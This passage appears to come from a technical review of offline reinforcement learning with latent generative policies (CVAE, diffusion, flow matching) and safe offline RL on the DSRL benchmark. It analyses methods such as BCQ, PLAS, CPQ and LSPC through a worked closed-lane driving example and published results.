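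*Behavior Regularization with Flow Latent Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Xia and Sun, keeps the flow but changes how the policy uses it, training a simple policy in the frozen flow's latent space. Because the flow is invertible, it preserves KL divergence, so penalising the policy's divergence from the latent prior is the same as penalising its actions' divergence from the modelled behaviour. With a CVAE, several latents can decode to the same action, so the latent penalty is only an upper bound on the action penalty. With either model, the penalty brings back the preference for common actions.

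### Posterior collapse

A CVAE can also fail through posterior collapse, which *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) describes as a poor local optimum in which the model learns to ignore the latent space. The encoder then returns the prior for every action, the KL term falls to nearly zero, and the decoder becomes an ordinary regression from state to action.

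In the obstacle example, a decoder trained on squared error would output the mean, −0.64, for every z. With equal numbers of detours and shortcuts, it would output 0 and crash. The consequences for BCQ and PLAS are severe:

- BCQ's ten candidates are identical, and the critic can influence the action only through the small perturbation.
- PLAS's policy stops learning, because the factor ∂a/∂z in its gradient is zero.

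ACT is less vulnerable to a collapse because it uses only z = 0 and can work well if its regression predicts one of the recorded actions. BCQ and PLAS are still restricted to decoded actions after a collapse, but the only action decoded for a given state may be one that nobody recorded.

As with ACT, a high weight on the KL term makes collapse more likely. In the obstacle example with squared error, marking the route in the latent removes 0.23 of error but takes 0.325 nats of information, so it raises the total loss if the KL weight exceeds about 0.71 (0.23/0.325). BCQ's weight for a one-dimensional action is ¼, well below this limit, but training can still collapse. Early on, the decoder has not learned to use the latent, so the information the encoder sends does not reduce the error, and the KL term pushes the encoder towards the prior.

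*SAMG* (2024) shows what collapse looks like in training. Its CVAE predicts next states instead of actions, but uses the same kind of objective. In collapsed runs on Hopper data, the KL loss was about four orders of magnitude lower than in healthy ones, and the encoder returned a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every input. Someone watching only the loss could mistake this for success. *SAMG* recommends raising the KL weight gradually, to give the decoder time to start using the latent, and simplifying the decoder on some tasks. It also recommends leaving states and actions unnormalised, because normalised states were highly likely to cause collapse.

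*ELAPSE* (2025) defines a related problem for offline reinforcement learning, latent action projection space collapse. The latent action projection space is the range of actions that a policy can reach from the latent space through the decoder. When posterior collapse shrinks this range, *ELAPSE* argues, policy optimisation deteriorates. It expands the range with batch normalisation, which rescales values to a set mean and spread across each batch of training records, and does not use the perturbations of earlier methods.

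If such rescaling gives the encoder's means a variance of g² in each latent dimension, the average KL term is at least g²/2 per dimension, so the encoder can no longer return the prior for every record. The latent may still not be useful, because the encoder also receives the state and its means could vary between states while staying the same for every action in a given state. The KL term would then be well above zero, but the latent would not distinguish a detour from a shortcut.

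*ELAPSE* reports state-of-the-art results on the D4RL benchmarks. Because it changes both the latent and how it uses perturbations, an overall score alone would not measure how much the wider range of actions contributes.

### Diffusion and flow matching

Many recent methods replace the CVAE with a model that builds each action in several steps. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. Flow matching trains a network to predict a direction of movement from noise to data. For a recorded action a and a noise sample z, training picks a random time u between 0 and 1 and forms the point

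a_u = (1 − u)z + ua

The network v receives this point, the state and u, and learns to predict the displacement a − z. To generate an action, the policy draws new noise and follows the predicted direction from u = 0 to u = 1. Neither model has a learned encoder that could collapse, and the starting noise comes from the same distribution in training and in use.

Such models need several steps to separate different actions. At u = 0, the point is pure noise and carries no information about which action it belongs to. The best prediction of the displacement is therefore the mean action minus z, and a policy that takes a single step outputs the mean. In the obstacle example this is −0.64, the same as the output of a collapsed CVAE. Two equal steps, with perfect predictions, give 0.8 tanh(0.8(z − 2.01)). This curve has the same form as the CVAE decoder above but is far less steep, and about 9%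 of draws steer near the obstacle. A sharp transition requires more steps.

In *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chae, Park and colleagues (2026) compared several models on the same artificial data, which had a single state and two-dimensional actions in four equally common clusters at the corners of a square. All the networks had four layers of 512 units.

| Model | Samples |
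|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | Centred between the clusters, where there is almost no data |
| CVAE | All four clusters, with noticeable samples outside the data |
| Diffusion, 10 steps | Worse than with 50 steps |
| Diffusion, 50 steps | Mostly within the data |
| Flow matching, 10 steps | Good match to the data |

With fewer than ten steps, flow matching also became significantly worse. This is direct evidence that a CVAE can be less faithful than newer alternatives, but it comes from one small problem, and Chae and colleagues do not report how many samples strayed. Greater fidelity would also not keep a policy out of the closed lane.

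The models also differed in how well they estimated density, which helps determine whether an action lies within the data. The CVAE's ELBO was quite different from the true density, and the diffusion model's ELBO barely separated the four clusters. The flow's density estimate was accurate. Flow Actor-Critic (FAC), a method by Chae and colleagues, uses this estimate to lower the critic's value for an action in proportion to max(0, 1 − p/ε), where p is the action's estimated density and ε is a threshold taken from the dataset. An action with a density above ε receives no penalty, however rare it is compared with the most common action.

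They tested FAC against 17 other methods, including Flow Q-Learning (FQL), which uses a similar flow policy but not this penalty. The table gives average scores on D4RL and on OGBench, a newer and harder set of tasks.

| Tasks | Best method with a Gaussian policy | Best method with a diffusion policy | FQL | FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGBench, without camera images | 31.0 | 25.3 | 43.6 | 60.3 |
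| D4RL locomotion | 90.9 | 87.1 | 71.8 | 88.2 |
| D4RL mazes | 76.9 | 79.2 | 83.5 | 90.5 |
| D4RL robot hand | 27.7 | 18.8 | 17.6 | 25.9 |

A more expressive policy was not always better. Gaussian policies led on two of the four groups, and the best one in both was EPQ, which uses a variational autoencoder's ELBO to set the strength of its penalties. The 17 methods did not include BCQ, PLAS, LAPO or ELAPSE, so the table does not show how a policy that acts through a CVAE would compare.

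A better generative model also leaves the problem that LAPO addresses unsolved. Chae and colleagues explain that when good actions are rare, a policy constrained to stay close to the data mostly imitates poor actions, while a loosely constrained policy chooses actions outside the data whose values the critic overestimates. FAC can constrain its policy more loosely because its corrected critic assigns low values to actions outside the data.

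### The case for a single pass

The main argument for a CVAE is that it needs only one decoder pass per action. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that diffusion usually needs tens or hundreds of steps, which can make it impractical for robots that need actions at high frequency.

Flow matching narrows the difference. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) compared it with diffusion on a simulated humanoid in a large maze. Flow matching performed well even with very few steps, while diffusion almost never succeeded with five or fewer.

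The computation is harder to avoid in training, because the critic needs new actions at every update. BCQ decodes ten candidates for each of 100 records, or 1,000 actions per update. A 20-step model would need 20,000 network evaluations to generate as many. *Compositional Average Velocity Modeling for Efficient Diffusion Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that generating actions takes up most of the computation in training both the policy and the critic.

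Training through many steps is also less stable. In PLAS, the critic's gradient passes through a single decoder, but in a multi-step policy it has to pass through every step. Chae and colleagues attribute the weaker results of several diffusion and flow methods to this difficulty. Even when a CVAE trains smoothly, though, its latent can collapse.

FQL and FAC avoid the problem by training a second network to turn noise into an action in one pass. This network's loss combines the critic's estimate with the squared distance from the action that the multi-step flow produces from the same noise. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* also uses a one-step generator. Like a CVAE's decoder, the network that acts takes a state and a random code and outputs an action, but it learns which action belongs to each code from a multi-step model.

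This network is also continuous, so it can still produce actions between the clusters. Chae and colleagues tested FQL and FAC by drawing 1, 10, 30 or 50 candidate actions from the one-step policy and taking the one with the highest estimated value. FQL's performance fell significantly as the number of candidates rose, much as EMaQ's had on some datasets, which suggests that its policy was producing out-of-distribution actions. FAC's performance stayed steady because its critic had learned to give such actions low values.

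## Unsafe trajectories in the DSRL benchmark

Neither term of the ELBO depends on whether an action is dangerous. If a tenth of the recorded drivers took a closed lane, a tenth of the actions sampled from an accurate model will take it too, and improving the model only brings its rate closer to the one in the data.

Most results so far come from D4RL, which rewards performance and sets no safety limits, so they cannot show how much this matters. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced a counterpart called DSRL, in which every recorded step has a safety cost as well as a reward.

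### The constraint and the normalised cost

A trajectory τ is the record of one episode. Let R(τ) be the sum of its rewards and C(τ) the sum of its costs, which are never negative. The learner has to find the policy π that solves

maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

where κ is the cost limit and the averages cover the episodes that π produces. Dividing a policy's average cost by κ gives its normalised cost, and a value above 1 counts as unsafe. DSRL also rescales rewards, so that 0 is the lowest return on record for the task and 1 the highest.

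The limit applies to the average cost per episode. If nine episodes have a cost of zero and the tenth has a cost of 40, the average is 4, which is within a limit of 5. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a soft constraint, whereas a hard constraint forbids violations at any step.

In the obstacle example, suppose an episode contains 20 such obstacles, each trip through a closed lane adds a cost of 1, and the limit is 5. A policy may then take the closed lane at up to a quarter of the obstacles. The recorded drivers took it at a tenth of them, so their average cost was 2 and their normalised cost was 0.4, which makes copying them safe by this measure.

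Copying the recorded actions stops being safe when too many of them are unsafe. Xu and colleagues point out that a policy may be unable to meet both a cost limit and a limit on divergence from the behaviour policy. If 90% of the recorded actions were shortcuts, a policy would have to cut that share to 25% to meet the cost limit, which would require a KL divergence of about 1.19 from the behaviour policy. If the divergence limit were 0.5, no policy could meet both limits.

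### Collecting the datasets

DSRL contains more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks. Twenty-one of the tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, where robots must either reach goals without touching hazards or run without exceeding a speed limit. Eight come from Bullet-Safety-Gym, which has similar robots and shorter episodes. The remaining nine are driving tasks in MetaDrive, where collisions, leaving the road and speeding incur costs.

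Liu and colleagues produced the unsafe behaviour deliberately. For the robot tasks, they trained several safe reinforcement learning algorithms online while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit, and they kept the policies fairly random so that the trajectories would vary. For MetaDrive, they varied the aggressiveness of a rule-based driver. They then plotted each trajectory by its total cost and total reward and filtered out trajectories from the crowded parts of the plot.

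This filter therefore partly determines the proportions of safe and unsafe behaviour in DSRL, and a CVAE trained on the data learns those proportions. They may differ from the proportions in any single driver's or robot's behaviour.

The number of trajectories that count as unsafe depends on the cost limit. Later studies commonly set it at 5 for MetaDrive and Bullet-Safety-Gym and at 10 for Safety-Gymnasium. The highest episode cost in each dataset is far above these limits, at 50 or 85 in the MetaDrive datasets, from 40 to 200 in Bullet-Safety-Gym and from 100 to 400 in Safety-Gymnasium.

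In many of the tasks, the highest recorded reward rises with cost, as it does for the closed lane. The main exceptions are Safety-Gymnasium tasks with random layouts, where a lucky starting position can give a high reward with zero cost.

### Choosing the best of several draws

Using a critic to select actions for reward changes how often the policy takes an unsafe one. If the closed lane has the higher value and each draw produces it with probability 0.1, the best of n draws is the closed lane with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Over 20 obstacles, this gives the following costs.

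| Policy | Share of closed lanes | Cost per episode | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 10% | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Best of two draws | 19% | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Best of three draws | 27% | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| Best of ten draws | 65% | 13.0 | 2.6 |
| Latent policy bounded to ±2 | up to 100% | up to 20 | up to 4.0 |

With only three candidates, the policy breaks the limit even though the data meets it. All the candidates lie within the support. A better critic would help with extrapolation error, but here the policy chooses the closed lane because the reward critic is accurate. The last row of the table shows PLAS, whose policy can learn to choose the closed lane every time.

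These figures assume that draws are not clipped. In the one-dimensional layout, BCQ's clipping would remove the shortcut, or it would remove the detour instead if shortcuts made up 90% of the data.

The usual remedy is a second critic, Q_c, which estimates future cost just as the first estimates future reward. A Lagrangian method multiplies the cost by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the reward. During training, λ rises while the estimated cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

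In the obstacle example, the closed lane is then worth 7 − λ and the detour 5. For any λ below 2, the policy picks the closed lane whenever it is among the ten candidates, which is 65% of the time. For λ above 2, the policy picks it only when all ten candidates take the closed lane, which happens once in ten billion times. No fixed value gives the permitted 25%, so λ may keep moving back and forth across 2.

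Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observed a similar jump on a task in which a drone flies in a circle. They trained policies with five fixed weights between 0 and 5, using an offline algorithm without a CVAE. As the weight increased, the normalised costs were 18.18, 16.52, 2.47, 0.00 and 0.00, and the rewards fell from 0.90 to 0.39. They note that choosing a good fixed weight would normally require testing the policies in the environment, which the offline setting does not allow.

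Adjusting λ automatically requires an estimate of the policy's cost, which in offline learning comes only from the dataset. If Q_c underestimates the cost of an unfamiliar action, λ stays low and the policy can take that action.

### Imitation, BCQ and CPQ compared

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 26 DSRL tasks with the strict limits of 10 and 5. It compares behavioural cloning of the whole dataset, BCQ with a Lagrangian penalty (BCQ-Lag) and Xu and colleagues' Constraints Penalized Q-Learning (CPQ). Each result is the average of three training runs with 20 test episodes each.

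| Method | Safety-Gymnasium cost | Reward | Bullet-Safety-Gym cost | Reward | MetaDrive cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 7.67 | 0.49 | 10.58 | 0.72 | 3.21 | 0.40 |
| BCQ-Lag | 12.58 | 0.52 | 10.63 | 0.71 | 7.48 | 0.59 |
| CPQ | 11.51 | 0.05 | 5.28 | 0.32 | 0.24 | −0.06 |

Keswani and colleagues had an interest in the outcome because they developed a competing method, FOCAL, which stayed within the limit on every task in their table. But the older methods' failures are too large to depend on fine details of the set-up. Behavioural cloning exceeded the limit on all 26 tasks and BCQ-Lag on 25.

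The cloned policy is an ordinary network, not a CVAE. Its costs show the result of plain imitation of these datasets, but a CVAE sampled from its prior could do somewhat better or worse.

BCQ-Lag had a higher cost than cloning on 17 of the 26 tasks, even though it includes a penalty for cost. On MetaDrive it also earned more reward, as expected if selecting for reward makes unsafe actions more frequent. The Safety-Gymnasium average is weaker evidence because one task, a running robot with a speed limit, contributes a cost of 57.06. Without that task, the averages are 7.0 for BCQ-Lag and 6.4 for cloning.

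Liu and colleagues had earlier found no such difference. They averaged over looser limits, from 10 to 80, and reported normalised costs of 3.03 for cloning and 3.29 for BCQ-Lag on Safety-Gymnasium, 3.36 and 3.11 on Bullet-Safety-Gym, and 2.06 and 2.05 on MetaDrive. The MetaDrive results disagree partly because the cloned policies differ. Cloning ignores the limit, so we can convert its normalised costs back into costs per episode, which are about 35 for Liu and colleagues but 16 for Keswani and colleagues.

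In both studies, BCQ-Lag is usually unsafe on these datasets, but the results do not establish that its critic makes it less safe than imitation. A direct test would draw actions from one trained CVAE, with and without selection by the critic, and compare the costs.

### CPQ: the CVAE as a detector

CPQ never executes an action from its CVAE. A separate policy network proposes actions, and the CVAE's encoder serves to detect unfamiliar ones. After training the CVAE on the dataset, CPQ repeats four steps:

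1. Draw several actions from the policy for a recorded state, and encode each one. If the KL divergence of the encoder's output from the standard normal prior is at least a threshold d, flag the action as out-of-distribution.
2. Update the cost critic on the recorded costs, and at the same time push up its estimates for the flagged actions. The push stops growing once their average passes 1.5 times the cost limit.
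3. Update the reward critic, counting the value of the next action as zero if its estimated cost is above the limit.
4. Train the policy to maximise the reward critic's estimate, again replaced by zero wherever the estimated cost is above the limit.

The target in step 3 is

r + γ · 1[Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ κ] · Q_r(s′, a′)

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Unsafe actions and unfamiliar ones are thus excluded by the same test. With accurate critics, and a limit tight enough to rule out the closed lane, the lane's value of 7 becomes 0 and the policy takes the detour. The method assumes that rewards are never negative. If the detour were worth −3, the zero assigned to an excluded action would look better.

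Xu and colleagues designed CPQ to avoid a preference for common actions, but its detector may reintroduce that preference. Suppose the encoder gives detours a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.84, and shortcuts a mean of 1.75 and a standard deviation of 0.41, so that each covers its own part of the prior. The KL divergence is then about 0.05 for a detour and 2.0 for a shortcut. The encoder has never seen steering at 0, and may give it a mean and standard deviation halfway between those of detours and shortcuts, in which case the divergence would be 0.47.

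The collision therefore looks more familiar than the shortcut, so any threshold that flags the collision also flags the shortcut. Flagging the shortcut does no harm in this case, but if most drivers had taken the closed lane, the detector would flag the safe detour.

Second, a neural critic cannot raise its estimates for some actions without affecting others. Xu and colleagues call their cost critic "distorted" because the high values spread to recorded actions near the edge of the data. They found that it worked badly in a Lagrangian method, so CPQ uses it only to decide whether an action's estimated cost is above or below the limit.

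If the distortion spreads far enough, the estimated cost of every action is above the limit. The policy's objective is then zero everywhere, and training no longer favours actions that earn reward. This may explain CPQ's results on MetaDrive, where its normalised cost was between 0.18 and 0.29 on every task and its normalised reward was between −0.08 and −0.04. A negative reward means that CPQ earned less than the worst trajectory in the dataset. A car that barely moves would also have a low cost, because it cannot speed and seldom leaves the road. CPQ met the limit on 12 of the 26 tasks in the benchmark, and its average reward was zero or below on all 12.

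When the cost critic underestimates cost, the test excludes too few actions. In a task where a simulated car must press buttons among hazards, CPQ's normalised cost reached 40.06. Liu and colleagues saw the same swings in their own experiments and attributed them to errors in estimating cost. In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, a small error in an estimated value often makes little difference, but near a cost limit it can change whether a policy treats an action as safe.

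### Training only on safe trajectories

The simplest remedy is to delete every trajectory that exceeds the limit and imitate the rest. Liu and colleagues tested this with behavioural cloning on all 38 tasks, again averaging the results over three limits.

| Tasks | All data: reward | All data: cost | Safe data only: reward | Safe data only: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.46 | 3.03 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
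| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.64 | 3.36 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| MetaDrive | 0.42 | 2.06 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

Filtering brought all three averages below 1 and made cloning safer than BCQ-Lag. The loss of reward varied widely. For a four-legged robot with a speed limit, the cost fell from 3.72 to 0.29 while the reward stayed at 0.98. On MetaDrive, the average reward fell by more than half.

Liu and colleagues write in their appendix that cloning only the safe trajectories stayed below the limit on every task, but their results table shows seven exceptions. The highest values were 3.38, on a task where a car drives in circles, and 3.25, on one of the hard MetaDrive tasks.

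The method fails more often under a stricter cost limit. With κ = 5, Chemingui and colleagues measured a cost above the limit on seven of the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. These costs ranged from 1.15 to 4.72, although every trajectory in the training data had met the limit. A likely cause is that the policy drifts away from the states in the safe trajectories.

Deleting whole trajectories removes good behaviour along with bad. A MetaDrive episode can last 1,000 steps. If each violation adds 1 to the cost, an episode of that length with six violations exceeds a limit of 5, and the filter discards at least 994 harmless steps. Xu and colleagues object that losing high-reward transitions in this way makes the resulting policy worse, since a learner could have joined the useful parts of unsafe trajectories to safe ones. Training on less data may also make the policy less safe. When Liu and colleagues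 varied the size of the datasets, most algorithms had lower costs with more data, and BCQ-Lag and CPQ were particularly sensitive to dataset size.

Recoveries are among the useful parts of unsafe trajectories. Suppose some drivers entered a closed lane, noticed the mistake and steered back out. Their trajectories may contain the only examples of how to leave the lane, and filtering them out would leave the policy with no guidance if it drifts there. Unsafe trajectories are also useful for training a cost critic. If the critic trains only on episodes with zero cost, it can fit the data by predicting zero everywhere, including for a collision.

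A filter based on a positive cost limit also keeps unsafe actions. Suppose drivers choose the closed lane independently at each of the 20 obstacles, with probability 0.1. About 99% of episodes then have a cost of 5 or less and pass the filter, and shortcuts still make up 9.8% of the actions in the filtered data. A policy that takes the best of ten draws from a CVAE trained on this data enters the closed lane 64% of the time, for a normalised cost of about 2.6. Keeping only episodes with no shortcuts would prevent this, but would leave only 12% of the data.

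### When the cost labels are wrong or missing

Filtering also depends on the recorded costs. DSRL's simulators label every violation, but a log from a real vehicle may record only collisions. If a driver passed through the closed lane without hitting anything, the trajectory would have a recorded cost of zero, and the filter would keep it as an example of fast, safe driving.

A few such errors can matter a great deal when a critic selects for reward. If the costs are missing for one shortcut in ten, removing the labelled ones reduces the share of shortcuts in the data from 10% to 1.1%. The best of ten draws then takes the closed lane about 10% of the time, the same rate as in the original data.

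Liu and colleagues tested how algorithms handle mislabelled data by relabelling up to 10% of the high-cost trajectories with low costs and high rewards. Several algorithms performed much worse. On Safety-Gymnasium, CPQ's reward dropped and its cost rose.

### Safe actions that add up to an unsafe path

Even correct labels for every step would not identify all the actions that lead to harm. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from an obstacle and keeps its speed for half a second, it has only 20 metres left and can no longer stop in time. Only the collision incurs a cost, not the steady driving or the hard braking before it. A filter that removes individual costly steps would therefore remove the collision but leave in the data the steps at steady speed that made it unavoidable.

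A cost critic can in principle detect an action that leads to a later collision, because it estimates the action's future cost as well as its immediate cost. But its estimate depends on how the policy behaves afterwards and on whether the critic has learned about collisions from the data. FISOR and FOCAL instead estimate whether the current state is feasible, meaning that some policy could avoid every later violation.

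Even a dataset of entirely safe episodes can produce an unsafe policy. Suppose half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, over several steps. A CVAE that draws a new latent at every step may steer left, then right, then left again, and reach the obstacle while still in the middle of the road. Each of these actions is common in the data, but no driver took them in that order.

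Some later methods keep the unsafe trajectories and use them to learn what to avoid. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) sorts the dataset into desirable and undesirable trajectories and trains the policy on both. LSPC, the method in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), also keeps every record but gives actions with a high expected cost less weight when training the CVAE.

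## LSPC: fitting the autoencoder to low-cost actions

Koirala and colleagues presented Latent Safety-Prioritized Constraints (LSPC) at ICLR 2025. LSPC trains a CVAE mainly on actions that lead to little future cost, then searches the latent space for high reward. Its training weights are exponential, like LAPO's, but favour low cost instead of high reward. Learned critics supply these weights, so the method's safety depends on how accurately they estimate cost.

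### Reward and cost critics from implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) keeps unrecorded actions out of the critic's target by learning a second network, V(s), for the value of a state:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ V(s′)

V learns only from recorded actions. With an ordinary squared error, it would settle on their average value, which is the value of the behaviour policy. IQL instead uses an asymmetric loss:

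|ξ − 1[u < 0]| · u²,  u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An error has weight ξ when the recorded action is better than V and 1 − ξ when it is worse. In the obstacle example, the average value is 5.2. Setting ξ = 0.7, as LSPC does, raises V to 5.41, and ξ = 0.9 raises it to 6. As ξ approaches 1, V approaches 7, the value of the best action in the support. So IQL can estimate the value of good recorded actions without generating any candidate actions.

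LSPC trains a separate pair of networks, Q_c and V_c, on the recorded costs. It reverses the sign of the difference in the asymmetric loss, so u = V_c(s) − Q_c(s, a). Suppose the detour leads to no future cost and the shortcut to an expected future cost of 1.5. The average over the data is 0.15, but with ξ = 0.7, V_c settles at about 0.07. Koirala and colleagues write that the asymmetry discourages underestimating cost, but their formula pulls V_c below the average, towards the lower-cost actions. They also train two cost critics and use the higher estimate, which does add caution.

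The reward critic V estimates the value of a policy that favours rewarding actions, while the cost critic V_c estimates the cost of a policy that favours low-cost actions. If the closed lanes are fast and the detours are safe, no single policy achieves both estimates.

### Weighting the records by cost

The CVAE maximises the usual ELBO, with each record multiplied by

ω = exp(λ(V_c(s) − Q_c(s, a)))

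The weight applies to both the reconstruction term and the KL term, so high-cost actions have less influence on the decoder and on the layout of the latent space. Koirala and colleagues set λ = 2 and cap the weights at 200.

V_c(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when we compare two of them. In the obstacle example, the critic's estimates differ by 1.5, which makes a detour's weight e^(2 × 1.5) = e³, or about 20 times a shortcut's. The shortcut's share of the weighted data is then

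0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 20.1) = 0.55%

In the one-dimensional layout, the boundary between the two routes moves from z = 1.28 to about 2.54. A policy that bounds its latents at ±2, as PLAS does, could no longer reach the closed lane.

If the critic swaps the two costs, the same weights raise the shortcut's share from 10% to 69% and move the boundary to about −0.50. The table below shows which routes a policy could then reach within three ranges of latents, assuming the decoder switches abruptly from one route to the other.

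| Shortcuts in the data | Cost estimates | Share after weighting | Boundary | Within ±0.25 | Within ±0.6 | Within ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Not used | 10% | 1.28 | Detour | Detour | Both |
| 10% | Correct | 0.55% | 2.54 | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| 10% | Reversed | 69% | −0.50 | Shortcut | Both | Both |
| 90% | Not used | 90% | −1.28 | Shortcut | Shortcut | Both |
| 90% | Correct | 31% | 0.50 | Detour | Both | Both |

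The last two rows show the advantage over BCQ. When 90% of the drivers took the closed lane, BCQ's clipping removes the safe route, but cost weighting can bring it back to the centre of the latent space. With reversed estimates, a range of ±0.25 keeps the policy in the closed lane even though 90% of the drivers avoided it.

Estimates can cause trouble without being completely reversed, because the exponential magnifies errors. With λ = 2, underestimating an action's cost by 1 multiplies its weight by e², or about 7.4. Errors that average to zero do not cancel out in the weights. Keswani and colleagues prove that normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ multiply the expected weight by exp(λ²σ²/2), which is also about 7.4 when λ = 2 and σ = 1. Their proof is for weights without a cap. A cap limits the damage, but the method then cannot distinguish between actions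 whose weights reach it.

On driving tasks, Koirala and colleagues go further and give zero weight to transitions with estimated costs above 0.02. This threshold is strict because, with γ = 0.99, even a violation of cost 1 that is sure to happen would have to be about 390 steps away for its discounted cost to fall that low. Because the method filters individual steps, it can keep the harmless parts of an unsafe trajectory, which a filter on whole trajectories would discard.

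### Three policies from one decoder

After training, the same decoder supplies three policies, which differ in how they choose the latent:

- The CVAE policy draws z from the full standard normal prior. It imitates the cost-weighted data, including whatever unsafe actions remain in it.
- LSPC-S draws z only from a region near the centre of the prior, with the range set to 0.25. Koirala and colleagues present it as the conservative policy.
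- LSPC-O uses a second encoder, which sees only the state and chooses a latent for high reward. A tanh function keeps its latents within a set range, usually also 0.25.

LSPC-O's encoder trains while the decoder's weights stay frozen. Its loss is

−exp(ζ(Q(s, a) − V(s))) · log p(a|s, z)

where z comes from the second encoder and ζ is 2. PLAS follows the critic's gradient to any action that the decoder can produce. LSPC-O instead looks for latents that reproduce recorded actions with high rewards, so its training never asks either critic about an unrecorded action.

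The second encoder is trained on the whole dataset, with weights that don't depend on cost. In the obstacle example, the reward weights favour the shortcut by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which gives it 86% of the total weight. The encoder is therefore trained to reproduce the shortcut, and only the decoder and the bound on the latent can prevent this. In the table's rows with reversed estimates or 90% shortcuts, widening the latent's range from 0.25 to 2 would always leave the closed lane within the encoder's reach.

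If the decoder's noise has a fixed spread, the loss is lowest at the weighted mean of the recorded actions. Here that mean is a steering value of about +0.57, which no driver used. A continuous decoder can produce that value if the permitted range includes the transition between the routes. The search for reward can therefore lead to an unrecorded action, even though both critics trained only on recorded ones.

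### The performance bounds

Koirala and colleagues prove bounds on how much reward LSPC-O can lose and how far it can exceed the cost limit. Let π be the learned policy, π_s the policy given by the cost-weighted CVAE, and π* the best policy that meets the limit. The proof assumes that

KL(π ‖ π_s) ≤ δ₁ and KL(π_s ‖ π*) ≤ δ₂

The excess over the cost limit is then at most

2C/(1 − γ)² · (√(δ₁/2) + √(δ₂/2))

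where C is the largest cost of a single step. Replacing C with the largest reward of a single step gives the bound on lost reward. The proof converts each divergence into a difference in action probabilities and adds the two. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from summing costs over time, and the other from the different states that different actions lead to.

The second assumption presupposes that cost weighting has worked. If the critic reverses the costs, δ₂ is large and the theorem, though still true, guarantees almost nothing. The bound includes neither the critic's error nor the width of the latent range. Koirala and colleagues leave the link between that width and cost to future work.

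Even when the weighting works, the bound can be too loose to be useful. Suppose the cost limit lets π* take the closed lane at a quarter of the obstacles, while π_s takes it 0.55% of the time. The divergence of π_s from π* is about 0.26. With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the bound on the excess is more than 7,000, although no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. If the limit forbids the closed lane entirely, the divergence is infinite, because π_s still takes it occasionally.

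According to two further theorems, the lost reward and the excess cost both shrink in proportion to 1/N^(0.25+v) for any v > 0, where N is the number of records. Koirala and colleagues infer that reducing the error to χ requires on the order of 1/χ⁴ records, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. The theorems assume that the dataset contains some safe records and that the family of possible policies is regular enough for a version of the central limit theorem to hold across all of them.

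They also assume that training minimises the learned policy's divergence from π* on the recorded states, which LSPC cannot do because π* is unknown. The proof wrongly uses the average difference between the policies over the data in place of the average over the states that π* visits. If π* spends all its time in states that make up a tenth of the data, and the learned policy differs from it by 0.5 there and by nothing elsewhere, the average is 0.05 over the data but 0.5 over the states that π* visits. Another step lets a quantity go to zero even though, by the central limit theorem, it keeps a normal spread. The proof therefore does not establish the stated rate, even for the idealised learner.

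Koirala and colleagues suggest that, with enough training, one safe record could ideally be sufficient. But more training does not change the weights. If one record in a million is safe, giving it a weight of 200 against about 1 for the others raises its share of the total weight to only 0.02%.

### Results on DSRL

Koirala and colleagues tested LSPC on 28 DSRL tasks, with three training runs each. They averaged normalised costs over limits of 10, 20 and 40 for MetaDrive and Bullet-Safety-Gym, and 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium. The figures for the other methods come from earlier publications. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) predicts actions from a requested reward and cost, and FISOR combines a diffusion policy with estimates of which states are feasible.

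| Method | MetaDrive reward | Cost | Safety-Gymnasium reward | Cost | Bullet-Safety-Gym reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning of safe trajectories | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| CDT | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| FISOR | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| LSPC-S | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| LSPC-O | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

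LSPC-O met the averaged limit on all 28 tasks and LSPC-S on 27. LSPC-O improved most over cloning safe trajectories on MetaDrive, where it earned four times the reward at half the cost. MetaDrive is also where the zero weights apply, so the filter on individual steps may account for part of the improvement. On Safety-Gymnasium, LSPC-O earned only slightly more than cloning. In the two tasks where a car must press buttons among hazards, it stayed safe but made no progress, with rewards of −0.01 and −0.12.

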